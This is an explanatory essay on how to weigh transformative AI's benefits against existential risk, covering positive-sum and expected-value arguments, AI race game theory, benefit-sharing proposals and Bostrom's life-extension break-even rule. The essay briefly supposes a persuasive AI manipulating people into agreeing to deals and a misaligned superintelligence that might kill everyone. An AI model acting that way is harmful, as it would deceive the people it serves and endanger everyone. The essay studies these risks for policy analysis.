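# Positive-sum arguments for transformative AI and the weighing of its risks and rewards

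## Positive-sum outcomes, expected value and tail risk

Advanced AI may bring very large benefits, including cures for many diseases and a great increase in wealth. It may also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about how to weigh these benefits against this risk when deciding whether to build or deploy such systems.

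Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the literature deals with an extreme case, superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human cognitive abilities. Some writers argue that if such AI could leave nearly everyone much better off, then delaying its deployment means losing benefits and failing to prevent deaths. They call this loss the cost of delay. Others answer that a large average benefit can hide a small or unknown chance of an irreversible disaster. Both camps borrow terms from game theory and economics, including "positive-sum", which they use in several senses.

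### What "positive-sum" can mean

A situation is zero-sum when whatever one party gains, another loses. Dividing a cake between two people is zero-sum if they value every slice equally. A situation is positive-sum when total gains can exceed total losses, so that all parties could gain, though they need not. Trade is the usual example. A Pareto improvement is a stricter notion because it requires that at least one party be made better off and none worse off.

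People who call advanced AI positive-sum sometimes mean only that the total can grow, which leaves open who gets the growth. Total wealth could rise from 100 to 150, for example, while one party's holding falls from 50 to 30. Economists call this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, because the winners could compensate the loser and still come out ahead, though the definition doesn't require them to do so.

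A much stronger claim is that everyone will in fact gain. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close to making it in August 2026. He wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that "the abundance of the future can be shared by everyone", which claims only that this is possible. He also promised free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people and an auction to keep the price of extra computing power low, and concluded that these would ensure a wide distribution of the benefits. But someone who can use superintelligence for free may still lose more in wages or political influence than they gain from using it. Zuckerberg's case for universal gain therefore depends on his forecast that employment will rise, as well as on access to AI.

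The remaining claim concerns expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Positive-sum" then means that expected gains exceed expected losses, which can be true even if not everyone will gain.

Suppose two people each have 10 years left to live. If they deploy an AI system, there is a 90% chance that both live another 30 years and a 10% chance that both die at once. Deployment gives an expected total of 0.9 × 60 = 54 years, against 20 years without it. Each person can expect 27 years instead of 10, so both might sensibly accept, despite the 10% chance of losing everything. If success instead gave one person 55 years and the other 5, the expected total would still be 54. Deployment would look just as good to anyone who considered only the total, but the person with 5 years would be worse off in every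 possible outcome.

### What it would take for everyone to gain

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, ask what policies would be needed for the gains to reach everybody. They assume that superintelligence arrives, without arguing that it will, and do not pick a theory of justice. Instead, they ask which way the arrival of superintelligence should shift a person's existing views, so someone who cares little about economic equality and someone who cares a great deal might both have reason to change their views.

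Everyone would bear the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so they think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. They call this desideratum universal benefit. They base it on the principle that policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk that others impose on them, especially when the victims could not be compensated afterward because they would be dead. They call this the Risk Compensation Principle. They also caution that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without rewarding them for the benefits they spread, could discourage useful experiments and leave incentives worse than before.

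In the two-person example, the principle counts against the split of 55 and 5 years because both people carry the same 10% risk of death. It does not help them if both die. As long as the probability of catastrophe is above zero, a sharing rule can make the gamble favourable to each person in expectation but cannot guarantee that everyone gains.

Compensating people is also different from getting their permission. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a sufficiently persuasive AI might talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and that agreement obtained that way would justify very little.

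Their second desideratum is called epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. In a rich enough world, even a tiny amount of generosity would do a great deal of good. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would pay every human being $40,000 a year and also provide excellent healthcare. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would take an output of about $6 quadrillion, which is roughly 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one measures it, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take around two centuries at that pace. They expect advanced AI to shorten this considerably. In such a world, it might matter little whether a super-rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its income, but it would matter enormously that it gives something. So they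 would put less effort into raising the average level of altruism and more into making sure that it never ends up at zero.

A good objection to this appeared in 2026 in the LessWrong comments on Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If extreme wealth means that a trace of kindness is enough to house and feed everyone, extreme power might mean that a trace of cruelty is enough to do harm on a similar scale. One commenter observed that human nature contains both, and that some people enjoy dominating others. Another answered that the economic motive for servitude disappears once machines outperform people at everything, but granted that the powerful could still mistreat the poor out of sadism, or kill them to use their atoms for something else. That answer helps if the powerful are mostly selfish but willing to be kind when it costs them almost nothing. It helps much less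 if even a few of them are malicious and nobody can restrain them, so a guaranteed minimum of generosity probably also requires some limit on power.

The third desideratum, continuity, includes limits on power. Bostrom and colleagues want to keep two kinds of upheaval from growing larger than necessary: concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, and permutation, in which people's future rank depends less on their present one. They do not predict either, but they think both are more likely to reach extremes during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times. If machines replace most labour, income shifts from wages to capital, which fewer people own. The first developer might gain an advantage that no rival can overcome. Automated policing could let a regime survive without public support. Much of the rapid growth in total output would come from the same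 replacement of labour that could concentrate wealth.

They are optimistic partly because nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where. Most people would rather have a secure moderate share than a small chance of a vast one, so nearly everyone has reason to agree now to something like mutual insurance. Most people would also prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Such an agreement presumably gets harder to reach as it becomes clearer who is likely to win.

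### Five choices behind any assessment

To judge whether deploying advanced AI is worth the risk, a person has to settle which options to compare, what would happen without deployment (the baseline), whose welfare counts, how to value the outcomes, and where the probabilities come from. Most disagreements are about one of these five questions. The main exception is the demand for consent, which concerns who may decide.

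In the two-person example, let B be the value of the baseline, S the value of a successful deployment, and p the probability of catastrophe, and count a catastrophe as zero. Deployment has the higher expected value when (1 − p) × S is greater than B, or equivalently when p is below 1 − B/S. If B is 20 years and S is 60, the break-even probability is two thirds. Changing one assumption at a time changes this threshold considerably.

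| Assumption | Break-even catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| The example as first given | 67% |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before (value rises with the square root of a person's years) | 42% |
| Ordinary medicine would have given each person 20 years anyway | 33% |
| The bad outcome is worse than death, at −60 years in total | 33% |
| Future people's 1,000 years of life also count, and only a catastrophe prevents them | 4% |

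The list of options comes first because an option can be better than one alternative and worse than another. Suppose the two people could wait until the catastrophe probability had fallen from 10% to 2%, but would lose two of the 60 years by waiting. Waiting would then be worth about 57 years, compared with 54 for deploying at once. So an argument that building superintelligence is better than never building it does not show that anyone should build it quickly. Several of the LessWrong commenters wanted to add other options to the list, such as research on ageing or on raising human intelligence.

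In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the baseline, a world without superintelligence, is not safe, because people keep dying in it. One commenter agreed but objected that the main analysis did not give medical progress its own probabilities. In the discussion, Bostrom granted that advances in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer for AI, but noted that progress in that field has been slow so far.

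The results in the table change most with whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, in the sense most common in this debate, only the interests of people who already exist count, while on an impersonal view the welfare of people who might exist later counts too. If the 1,000 future years are included, the 10% chance of catastrophe carries an expected loss of 102 years, against an expected gain of 36 from success. Catastrophe is then a tail risk, an unlikely outcome so bad that it can dominate the assessment. Bostrom and colleagues also think it plausible that most minds that ever exist will be digital, and counting their welfare would add another very large number to the calculation.

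Valuing outcomes requires deciding how to treat risk and what to measure. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, and a person who refuses is not treating every year as equally valuable. Häggström objects that Bostrom counts well-being but leaves out most of what people want, including Häggström's own wish for future generations to exist. A scale whose lowest value is zero, for extinction, also can't represent anything worse, such as the lasting servitude that some commenters feared more than death.

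Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, because none has happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does not commit to an estimate and works through starting values from 1% to 99%. In a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when no single set of probabilities has good support. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the other choices that set the break-even point. If that point is 67%, people whose estimates are 1% and 50% can agree to go ahead, but if it is 4%, people whose estimates are 1% and 10% would reach opposite conclusions.

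One response is to handle ordinary effects and extreme ones separately. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with both the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons, and recommends treating its median effects as governable while preparing strong guardrails for its tail risks. This is sensible but incomplete, because guardrails take time and money, and someone still has to decide how much of the median benefit to give up for them.

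### How the debate developed

The modern argument starts with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculated what humanity loses by delaying advanced technology and concluded that, if all possible future lives count, safety matters far more than speed. A later paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, drafted from 2016 to 2018, listed both rapid progress and safety as policy aims. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large enough expansion of resources would make fighting over shares a poor strategy.

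Formal growth models of safety are older than the current debate about AI. The economist Charles Jones argued in 2016 that a society growing richer may do well to restrain growth for the sake of safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the same mechanism to existential risk in 2020. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, Jones asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress and under what conditions it should stop. Bostrom (2026) considered the interests of people already alive and found that, for them, even a high risk from AI could be worth accepting. He left out a planned analysis that also counted future generations because the paper was getting too long.

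## Whether shared abundance leads rivals to cooperate

If advanced AI makes the total supply of resources large enough, rivals may have less reason to fight over their shares. Drexler calls this idea "Paretotopian goal alignment", joining "Pareto" to "utopia". He defines a Paretotopian outcome as one that many different people would strongly prefer to the present, because almost everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off.

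### A thousandfold expansion

Drexler begins with two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, set at 1. He assumes that value rises with the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. He then lets the stock grow, first by 50% and then a thousandfold. The table gives the value of each outcome relative to the starting point, which counts as zero.

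| Total resources | Equal share | 90% share | The remaining 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

Without growth, one party can gain only if the other loses. With 50% growth, both can gain, but a 90% share is worth more than twice as much as an equal share and leaves the other party worse off than before. With thousandfold growth, an equal share is worth ln 1,000 = 6.91 and a 90% share is worth only slightly more, ln 1,800 = 7.50. Even the party with the remaining 10% has 200 times what it started with.

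Drexler said in his 2018 talk that "greed brings risk", because a party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance, which could lead to a fight. If a failed grab returns the grabber to its starting point, grabbing 90% is worthwhile only when (1 − q) × 7.50 is greater than 6.91, where q is the chance of failure. That requires q to be below about 8%. After 50% growth, grabbing would be worthwhile at any q below 59%. The logarithm makes a large difference to these results. If value rose in direct proportion to resources, grabbing would be worthwhile at any q below about 44% even after thousandfold growth.

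### Where the argument gets its force

The difference between an equal share and a 90% share is ln 1.8, or 0.59, in every row of the table. On a logarithmic scale, growth adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't make the bigger share less appealing. It only increases how much rivals would lose if a fight destroyed the growth.

Suppose instead that growth goes ahead whoever wins, and a failed grabber ends up with 10% of whatever exists. Grabbing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is below 27%, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. If failure leaves the grabber with only a hundredth of its original holdings, that threshold falls to about 5% after thousandfold growth. The argument is therefore strongest for rivals who could ruin each other, such as nuclear powers, and much weaker for two companies if the loser just ends up with a smaller market share.

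Drexler partly concedes this in a note on utility functions. He observes that most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million, although a logarithmic utility function values the two equally. He concludes that the value people see in an outcome depends on their current position. One way to represent this is with a curve that levels off, such as 1 − 1/x, where x is a party's wealth as a multiple of what it has now. An equal share of the thousandfold total is then worth 0.999 and a 90% share 0.9994, so trying to grab the larger share is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 2,250. On this curve, growth does weaken greed. But the curve is an assumption about psychology, and it seems safer for households than for governments or for founders who are already billionaires.

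His argument also depends on rivals treating the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold expansion is equivalent to about seventeen successive expansions of 50%. A government that looks only one step ahead will be in the middle row of the table at every step and never reach the bottom row. This is why he insists that rivals must understand the prospects in advance. In the talk he admitted that such assumptions were still outside serious policy discussion, and proposed that unofficial diplomacy prepare draft agreements for use when events discredit business as usual.

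Understanding how much there is to gain could also make rivals less willing to cooperate. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. If rivals believe that the shares they hold when it arrives will be permanent, knowing how much wealth is coming gives them more reason to scramble.

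### Rank, power and security

Growth can't increase the supply of some things people want. Economists call a good positional when its value depends on having more than others, as with rank. If two parties care only about being ahead of each other, their contest stays zero-sum even if resources grow a thousandfold. Drexler replies that growth could make everyone richer while preserving the present order, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people having orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy those who want to keep their rank, but it wouldn't satisfy a country that wants to overtake another. He grants that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

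Security is harder still, because a rival that is a thousand times richer can buy many more weapons. Drexler answers that sufficiently good defensive systems would let one party hold far more resources without threatening another. He offers little argument for this and says it needs further investigation. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists it among the assumptions behind this kind of optimism, along with the assumption that nobody gains the power to dictate outcomes alone. Both assumptions concern military technology and politics, and could turn out false even in a very rich world.

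### How a shared catastrophe can fail to deter

Game-theoretic models of the AI race usually start from the fear of being dominated. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) assumes that whoever first deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, takes almost everything. An earlier version dates from December 2025. There are two players, and both value resources in direct proportion. The AI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, no matter who deployed it. S is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

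- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Leading is better than following when V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and D has no effect on when the players deploy.

When π = 90%, I = 1, D = 100 and S = 0, each player prefers to lead once V passes 1.1. But the leader expects a net gain from deployment only when V is above 12.2, and the two players together only when it is above 23.3. Tan calls the range from 1.1 to 12.2 the "suicide region", where each player would deploy despite expecting a net loss. If D doubles to 200, the top of this range rises to 23.3 while the bottom stays at 1.1. He therefore expects little good from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everybody.

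The incentive to race is stronger if each player believes it is the more careful one. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. With D at 100, it would want to deploy first even if the AI had no economic value, just to prevent the rival from doing so. Tan sees this reasoning in how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have justified their companies' part in the race.

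The result depends heavily on what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival then deploys an equally unsafe system, so holding back saves nobody, and neither player considers the possibility that no one deploys. He defends this by arguing that the race is already under way. That reasonably describes a player who is certain its rival won't stop, but it takes for granted that the two couldn't both stop.

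### When restraint is in a rival's interest

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) do allow both sides to hold back in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the policy research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

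Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 20%, the gain is 24. If c is below 24, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 24, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once the rival has accelerated, a country bears c either way, so c cancels just as D does in Tan's model. The two models give the same best response to a racing rival, but differ in whether they assume the rival will race.

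Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them. While AGI is unlikely in any given round, the returns from ordinary AI matter most, and restraint is fairly easy to sustain if the slower pace yields higher returns in the meantime. As AGI comes closer, the prize for reaching it matters more relative to those returns.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds superintelligence, W to winning and −D to a catastrophe. Mutual restraint is then stable if the probability of catastrophe is above W / (W + D). The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With no deployment cost and no prize for second place, this threshold is also the boundary of Tan's suicide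 region. The post therefore concludes that an agreement could hold under the same conditions in which Tan predicts a ruinous race. A commenter noted that W might be enormous for an individual leader, who could see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living indefinitely.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for everyone. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser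 of a safe race gets nothing. When uncertainty about the technology, σ, is low, a small advantage in capability or speed nearly decides the race.

For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a state that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12%, so racing is worse than pausing once C is above 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers the chance of winning to 18% and the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, so a state would pause only if C were above 8.9. The table shows how these thresholds change under their formulas.

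| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses: C above | Pause even if the rival races: C above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the top row, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State with an 88% chance of winning if both act alike (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | any level | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each does best by matching the other, which Roussel and colleagues call a world of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence gave a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing assume, a race for it would make war between great powers more likely. Unequal rivals can make different choices, with the leader pausing and the laggard racing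 to catch up when C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

In this model, unlike Tan's, holding back can prevent a catastrophe, because the state that pauses might still win and would then win safely. This is a generous assumption, since pausing states build superintelligence with no risk and lose nothing by the delay except perhaps their place in the race. If delay had other drawbacks, racing would be more tempting. Nobody has measured C, either. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of it is rising, and cite expert statements, American polls, the new national safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence shows that officials have taken the danger more seriously, but not that any government puts C above 1.6.

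The size of the winner's advantage is also in dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't remove nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. An attacker could never test a disarming first strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, disconnected systems or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the loser of the race keeps its independence, W is well below 1, and restraint becomes easier. But Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to disarm it might attack first.

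### Checking on a rival

In the world of trust, a state's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival has paused. With equal rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival has paused. If it puts C at 4, 31% is enough. Verification can provide some of that confidence, and Abraham and colleagues consider it essential because even countries whose interests favour restraint will accelerate if they think their rival is accelerating.

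AI is hard to inspect, however. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look into military and commercial secrets. They would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that makes military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing used to train AI, track the chips and check what they are used for, while leaving today's safe applications available. Counting chips is probably easier than judging what a program is for. But the proposal would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and research is much easier to hide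 than a data centre.

Good monitoring can also make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan expects it to calm both sides while it shows that neither is close to AGI. Once it shows that one side is close, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Reducing that temptation requires a better outcome for the loser.

### Making a share worth waiting for

Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. One is a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To align the race with both players' interests, the deposit would have to be 2D, and he accepts that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of global ruin. The other is to share the prize. In the numerical example above, removing the suicide region would require giving the loser 48% of the prize. Promising 10% raises the value at which players rush to deploy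 only from 1.1 to 1.4.

A tiny fraction of a vast economy could lift everyone out of poverty, but in Tan's model sharing that fraction does almost nothing to slow a race, partly because he assumes that players value resources in direct proportion to the amount. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, a tenth of a thousandfold total is worth 5.30, about three quarters of the value of an equal share, and a rival that was sure of getting it would have much less to fear from losing. So modest sharing could slow a race between rivals who mainly want to be prosperous and secure, but probably not one between rivals who want to dominate.

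Proposals for sharing have multiplied since 2025. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether they share resources for developing AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, or money (such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue). They suggest that a country might gain more by cutting its own AI programme and accepting a credible share than by entering a risky race. They also warn that sharing technology could intensify a race by narrowing the gap between the leader and the laggard. There is a related danger in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the level of C at which an 88% favourite would pause against a racing rival rises from 1.4 to 8.9 as the two become equals. Sharing money carries less of this risk, though recipients could spend it on chips.

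*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a "Windfall Trust", which would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for all living people. Oxford University's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution and technology transfer with controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats shared AI resources as a reason for states that are not leading AI development to sign. These schemes are mostly for countries that are not in the race. They might persuade many countries to sign a treaty, but they do little to ease the fear in the United States and China of losing to the other. Dennis and colleagues note that both powers could use shared benefits to recruit allies against each other, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that this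 rivalry already shapes how AI's benefits spread.

A promise to share the benefits of AI also has to hold after the country that made it has won the race. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen considers how the United States could make its commitments believable. It could build a record of keeping smaller commitments, or place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. He adds that benefits which are easy to withdraw, such as online access to a model, require more trust than cash does. But he sees no ready solution if one country gains such an advantage that it can break any agreement without consequences, which is also when the loser most needs the promise to hold.

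A partial remedy is for the leader to give its rival something that can't be taken back, before either side has won. This could be a stake in the leading companies. It could also be what Justen calls power-sharing, such as a veto over deployment or copies of the most advanced models. A veto would protect the weaker side better than a promise of income, but the leader would have to give up some control while it was still ahead. Copies of the models would also close the gap between the two sides, which would bring the dangers just described.

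Governments have begun to discuss AI together. All 193 United Nations member states took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, though Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the United States and China moving apart. In September, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each saw the other as the problem. Later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round of talks set for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that the risk was shared but that competition loomed.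 An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not let either side check what the other is training or oblige the winner to share anything.

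## The argument that refusing advanced AI also costs lives

An agreement to hold back would have a price even if every country kept it, because people would go on dying of things that advanced AI might have cured. Bostrom builds his case against giving up superintelligence on those deaths. It has four premises:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will follow within a few decades if nothing changes.
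2. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and so greatly extend life.
3. Only the interests of people who already exist count.
4. What serves those interests is a longer expected life, adjusted for how good the years are.

He concludes that launching superintelligence would be better for living people than never launching it, even at a high risk of extinction. The argument also depends on an assumption he discusses separately, that no other technology would extend life as much soon enough to help them.

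About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence worked as he hopes, it would prevent roughly nine in ten of these deaths. He assumes that people would still die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which comes to about 16,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people.

### Russian roulette or surgery

In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Roman Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can simply decline to play. Bostrom thinks this leaves out what happens to those who decline, and he prefers the comparison to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing chance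 each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill them immediately, but if it works they gain many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how they feel about risk, how much they care about the distant future, whether a better surgeon might become available later, and how much better life would be afterwards.

The surgery comparison correctly shows that declining isn't safe, but it is appealing partly because a patient with a few months to live has little to lose. If only expected lifespan mattered, a patient with seven months left and a chance of 20 years should accept up to a 97% risk of dying in surgery. Bostrom calculates the same limit for humanity, but the average living person has decades left. If a surgeon offered a healthy 30-year-old 1,400 years of life at a 90% risk of immediate death, refusing would seem quite reasonable. One commenter on LessWrong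 complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family.

Superintelligence also differs from heart surgery because there are no earlier attempts from which to calculate survival rates, and a failure would kill people's families along with them.

### The break-even rule

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today would live another 40 years without superintelligence. To estimate life expectancy with superintelligence, he starts from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. If that rate stayed at 0.07% for life, a person could expect to live about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). He considers this conservative because it ignores any reduction in accidents, infections and suicides, as well as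 stranger possibilities such as copying minds onto computers.

Suppose the choice is between launching now and never launching, and a launch kills everyone at once with probability x. As in the two-person example, launching raises life expectancy when x is below one minus the ratio of the two lifespans:

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

The general rule uses hazard rates. Let m0 be a person's chance per year of dying without superintelligence and m1 the chance per year after a successful launch. With a constant hazard rate m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is worth more when

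x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the formula again gives 97.1%. The table shows how the limit changes with the length and quality of life after a successful launch. The rows for 60 and 1,400 years are Bostrom's, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
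|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11% | 56% | 91% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 80 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%. So when quality of life stays the same, the limit depends mainly on the size of the medical gain. A large enough improvement in quality can produce a high limit without a large medical gain, as the last column shows, but there is no unit for measuring whether life is ten times as good. Accepting that factor largely determines the limit before any medical gain is counted.

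Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that he picked the number 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. The constant death rate is also a simplification. At 1 in 40 a year, it is about three times the real rate, because real deaths come mostly in old age. This doesn't affect the break-even point, which depends only on the 40-year average, but it would exaggerate the number of lives lost to a short delay.

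The limit applies to the probability of extinction, which is lower than the probability of misalignment if a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all people. Bostrom therefore suggests that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100%. But if a misaligned superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everyone, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the survivors could then expect to live more than 80 more years, so Bostrom would have to assume that an AI with the wrong goals would still provide the medicine.

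### Whether the medicine would follow, and how soon

In the simple model, every launch that doesn't kill everyone gives people the full 1,400 years. Bostrom describes what this might involve, such as regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, but does not say how likely it is. The conclusion can hold even if such a large gain is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. The average is then 194 years, and the break-even probability is still 79%.

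How soon the treatments arrive also matters less than one might expect. If they took 20 years and people kept dying at the old rate until then, the limit would fall only to 95%. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to have little effect on death rates at first, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach enough people worldwide. A superintelligence might design better drugs and trials, but it would still have to learn how a treatment affects the human body over many years. Forecasters differ widely on how fast medicine could advance.

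These results hold up so well because the calculation counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's later models use a discount rate of 3% a year as their medium case. At that rate, an expected 40 years are worth about 18 and an expected 1,400 years only about 33, so the break-even probability falls from 97% to 44%. If the treatments also take 20 years, it falls to 21%. A person who discounts the future at this fairly ordinary rate would therefore reject most of the risks that the simple rule permits, unless they also expected life to become much better.

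Another adjustment makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which value rises with the 0.74 power of a person's years, and this alone lowers the limit only to 93%. But anyone whose preferences followed that curve would also accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. Bostrom himself says few people would take that bet at even odds, and probably not many more would at 60 to 40. People are probably more cautious about their own lives than the curve implies.

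A commenter on LessWrong asked why everyone should get the treatment, and suggested that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires might. In that case, the average gain would be about four and a half hours. A less extreme case is a bigger problem for the rule. If a tenth of living people got the full 1,400 years and the rest got nothing, the average would be 176 years and the break-even probability 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit.

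### Other routes to a longer life

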